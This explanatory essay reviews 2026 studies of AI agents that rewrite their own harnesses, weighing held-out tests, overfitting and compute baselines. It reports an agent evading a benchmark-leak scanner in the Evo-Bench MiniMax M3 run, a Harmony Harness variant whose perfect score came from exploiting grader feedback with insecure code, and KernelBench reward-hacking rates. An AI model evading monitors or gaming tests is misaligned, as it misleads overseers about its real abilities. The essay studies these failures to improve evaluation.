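*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang et al., 2026) measures how well different models can improve a harness. Each of nine models starts from the same simple harness and edits it, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash always does the tasks. If each model did the tasks with the harness it had edited, a stronger model would score higher just because it is better at the tasks.

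The tasks come from five existing benchmarks and cover web search, office work and general assistance. The editor can study 160 visible tasks, along with the answers and the tested agent's transcripts, for up to 20 rounds or 48 hours. The benchmark then freezes the editor's final version and tests it on 448 held-out tasks.

Reading the answers helps the editor diagnose failures, but the editor could also copy them into the harness. The tested agent therefore works in a separate environment without the answers or scoring files. A scanner checks what the agent retrieves from the web for leaked benchmark material, and an attempt that fails this check scores zero. Another AI agent reviews the full transcripts for signs that the tested agent tried to evade the scanner. It found such evasion only in the MiniMax M3 run, and Huang and colleagues corrected that model's score.

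For three of the lower-scoring editors, they report both visible and held-out results:

| Editor | Best version, visible tasks | Final version, visible tasks | Final version, held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 49.7 | 45.4 | 39.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 46.5 | 42.6 | 39.1 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 45.9 | 45.9 | 38.7 |

The starting harness scored 29.7 on the held-out tasks, so all three editors improved it by 9 or 10 points. But their best scores on the visible tasks were 7 to 10 points higher than their final held-out scores. Luck explains part of this gap, but two of the editors also submitted a later version that was worse than their best, and the visible tasks may be slightly easier, since Qwen's score on them started at 33.0. Publishing the starting harness's score on both sets would let readers subtract the difference in difficulty.

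Among the editors, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest held-out score (46.3), followed by Claude Opus 4.8 (45.8). Each editor had only one run, and the score of unchanged code varied by about 2 points between tests on the visible tasks, so the ranking is weak evidence of which editor is better. A combination of harnesses built by people scored 47.5.

About four fifths of GPT-5.6 Sol's 16.6-point gain came from the search tasks. The starting harness had no dedicated search tool, and the editor added one. This is a real improvement, but much easier than improving a harness that already works well. Huang and colleagues also describe beating the human-built harness on general tasks as a milestone, but the margin was two tasks out of 64 (59.4 against 56.3).

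The choice of tasks also makes the gains larger than they would be on an ordinary mix. Huang and colleagues built 12 trial harnesses and favoured tasks that the better ones were more likely to solve. This makes the benchmark more sensitive, but a 16.6-point gain on these tasks doesn't imply a similar gain on the full benchmarks. Four models wrote the trial harnesses, and three of them later ranked in the top three as editors. They may be the best editors, but the selection could also favour tasks that respond to their kind of edits. Choosing tasks using harnesses written by other models would test this.

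### A perfect score on the search tasks

Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *Harmony Harness*, study agents that have to write secure code. In one of their benchmarks, SecRepoBench, the agent fills in a missing piece of a real C or C++ program. The program must pass its ordinary tests and also withstand a known attack. The loop uses 30 search tasks, and there are two held-out sets of 30, one with kinds of crash that appear in the search tasks and one with new kinds. These are the percentages of tasks on which the code was both working and secure:

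| Version | Search tasks | Held-out, familiar crashes | Held-out, new crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 46.7 | 50.0 | 36.7 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 60.0 | 53.3 | 33.3 |
| Meta-Harness | 53.3 | 56.7 | 43.3 |
| Full Harmony Harness | 76.7 | 86.7 | 66.7 |
| Variant with raw error feedback | 100 | – | – |

The variant in the last row scored 100% for working code, for security and for both together. Its editing model could read the grader's raw error messages, and the loop accepted any version that passed at least as many ordinary tests as before. But Yu and colleagues read the transcripts and found that the code was not secure, so they call the score an artifact. The agent could not edit the grader in this run. Yu and colleagues blame the acceptance rule, which relied on the same tasks the editor was trying to pass.

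The paper's tables include no held-out scores for that variant. The held-out scores of 86.7% and 66.7% are for the full Harmony Harness, which separates general improvements from those specific to one benchmark and plans a workflow for each task. A version that rewrote the harness as a single block averaged 35.0% over the two held-out sets, below the starting harness's 43.3%.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's gain also failed to carry over. Its score rose by 13.3 points on the search tasks and 3.3 on familiar crashes, but fell by 3.4 on new ones. Some of its versions had the search tasks' bugs written into their code. One was written as if every task involved reading past the end of a buffer while decoding text. This test used a different base model and only 30 search tasks, so it doesn't contradict the original results, but it shows that a loop that produced general improvements in one study may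 not do so in another.

The full Harmony Harness gained more on familiar held-out crashes (36.7 points) than on the search tasks (30.0 points). Selection normally makes the gain larger on the search tasks, but the difference here is only two tasks and could easily be chance.

Yu and colleagues also report a combined held-out score of 58.3% for a version without the workflow planner. This was the highest of three scores, one for each generation of the search (50.0%, 58.3% and 56.7%). Reporting the highest of several held-out scores is a form of selection, although it made little difference here because the last generation scored almost as well.

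### Seven improvements to an AI research agent

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied the loop to an agent that does AI research. This agent receives a working program and tries to raise the program's score, for example by training a better model, until it has spent a fixed amount of money. A second agent edits the research agent's code. The system accepts an edit only if it raises the research agent's average score on data hidden from that agent.

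Over eight days, the second agent proposed 99 rewrites, and the system accepted seven. The average score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Engineers at Weco AI, the company behind the study, had spent two years developing an agent that scored 0.749.

Srikanth and colleagues call these scores private, but the system used them to choose every winner, so 0.778 is probably somewhat too high. Hiding the data was still useful, because about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that produced a score had improved the visible results but not the hidden ones.

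The better evidence comes from four benchmarks that played no part in the search. ALE-Bench has optimisation problems from programming contests, MLE-Bench has machine-learning competitions, FML-Bench has research code to improve, and WeatherBench 2 provides the basis for a weather-forecasting task:

| Benchmark | Starting agent | After step 47 | After step 85 (final) | Human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
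| ALE-Bench, contest performance | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench, percentile as a fraction | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench, improvement in % | 15.0 | 19.7 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| WeatherBench 2, gain in forecast skill | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

The final agent clearly beat the starting agent on the first three benchmarks. It also did much better on the weather task, though that was only one task with three runs. Its lead over the human-built agent was clear only on ALE-Bench, and was at most about one standard error on MLE-Bench and FML-Bench.

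The system accepted two more rewrites after step 47. Each raised the selection score, but on the outside benchmarks they produced a clear improvement only on ALE-Bench. Judged by the selection score alone, the agent would have seemed to be still getting better at research in general.

Some of the overall gain came from fixing an obvious weakness. The starting agent, a deliberately simplified version of an older one, put its entire history into most prompts. The final agent used short summaries instead, so its prompts were up to about 50 times smaller by the end of a run. This is a real gain in efficiency, because shorter prompts leave money for more attempts on a fixed budget, but an agent that already manages its history well may not be able to improve in the same way.

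Srikanth and colleagues also tested for reward hacking with KernelBench, the graphics-chip tasks described earlier, which the search had not used. They counted a case as hacking if the kernel crashed or lost more than half of its speedup when used to train a whole model. The rate fell from 55% for the starting agent to 39% at step 47 and 32% for the final agent. The human-built agent's rate was 39%.

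This is a fall from 21 to 12 of the 38 cases. An agent that finds fewer speedups will also have a lower rate, so evaluations should report the number of speedups that survived alongside the rate. The result is encouraging because the search did not select for it, but it doesn't show which rewrites caused it.

The word "recursive" could also mislead, because the human-built agent did the editing in the main run and the improved agent was not yet improving itself. In a separate test, the version from step 47 was the editor for three runs of 50 steps. These runs ended with an average score of 0.780, compared with 0.782 when the human-built agent did the editing. Srikanth and colleagues consider this inconclusive. The study is good evidence that the loop produced a better research agent, but not that it produced a better editor of agents.

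### When the benchmark itself is wrong

A false gain can show up on held-out tasks if they come from the same faulty benchmark. As an invented example, suppose 20 of every 100 tasks have tests that reject correct programs unless they use a function name that isn't in the instructions. An agent solves 60 of the other 80 tasks and none of these 20. If it then rewrites itself to use a naming convention that satisfies half of the faulty tests, its score rises from 60% to 70% with no improvement in programming. A fresh sample of tasks from the benchmark will show the gain too, because some of their tests have the same fault. Using a different benchmark or having people check the tests could expose the problem.

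A fault can also affect the search. In the research-agent study, one task's scoring script failed on every test case if any one case failed. The final agent's code included a small patch that prevented this. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the agent repaired the script instead of exploiting it. But the patch could raise the score on that task without making the agent better at research. Scoring the starting agent again with the repaired script would show how much of the rise from 0.703 to 0.778 came from the repair.

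### What a convincing test needs

Held-out tasks from the same benchmark can show that an agent scored best by chance, and a different benchmark can show that it has adapted to the first one's conventions. Yu and colleagues tested harnesses across two benchmarks, SecRepoBench and BaxBench, whose tasks require writing complete web back ends. The harness developed on SecRepoBench scored 57.1% on BaxBench, compared with 42.9% for the starting harness. The one developed on BaxBench scored 70.0% on SecRepoBench, compared with 46.7% for the starting harness. Meta-Harness scored below the starting harness in both directions.

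Running the edited harness with a different base model, without further edits, shows whether the changes are useful in general or only compensate for one model's weaknesses. Srikanth and colleagues ran their starting and final agents with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 as well as the original Gemini 3 Flash. The final agent did better with all three on ALE-Bench, but on MLE-Bench its score with Fable 5 stayed within one standard error of the starting agent's. The ALE-Bench gains may partly reflect the starting agent's trouble with long contexts, since 48 of its runs in this comparison exceeded the context limit.

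Huang and colleagues also tested different models, but they reran the editing process for each one. Their results show that editors can improve harnesses for several models, but not that one edited harness works with all of them. With GLM-5.2 as the tested model, Qwen3.7-Max's edits raised the overall score from 38.0 to 42.7 but lowered the score on general tasks from 73.4 to 46.9.

The edited and original agents should also use the same number of tokens per task. On BaxBench, the full Harmony Harness used about 63,000 tokens per task and the starting harness about 32,000. The share of search tasks with working and secure code rose from 42.9% to 67.9%. If the starting agent had used the extra tokens for a second, independent attempt, at least one attempt could have succeeded on up to 1 − 0.571² = 67.4% of tasks. The real figure would be lower, because some tasks fail every time and the agent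 can't run the hidden attack to pick the better attempt. Without a comparison at equal token use, it is unclear how much of the gain came from better code in the harness and how much from doing more work per task.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) proposes this kind of baseline. The unedited agent can sample several answers and choose one by voting or with a checker, or it can revise a single answer repeatedly. It gets the same feedback and the same amount of computation as the agent with the edited harness. If the edited harness can't beat repeated sampling under these conditions, there is little reason to search for edits.

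*Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) finds that overfitting or extra computation accounts for a large share of the gain in many settings. Overfitting was the main cause on ALFWorld and the mathematics benchmark LiveMath, while extra computation was the main cause on CREATE. On SWE-bench, a clearer improvement remained after accounting for both. The cause of a gain therefore has to be measured separately on each benchmark.

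The cost of the search matters too. GPT-5.6 Sol's editing run in Evo-Bench cost more than $500, excluding the cost of running and grading the tested agent. That is at least 50 cents per task over 1,000 later tasks, which could instead pay for extra attempts by a simpler agent. Over 100,000 tasks, it falls to about half a cent per task, so even a small lasting improvement could be worth it.
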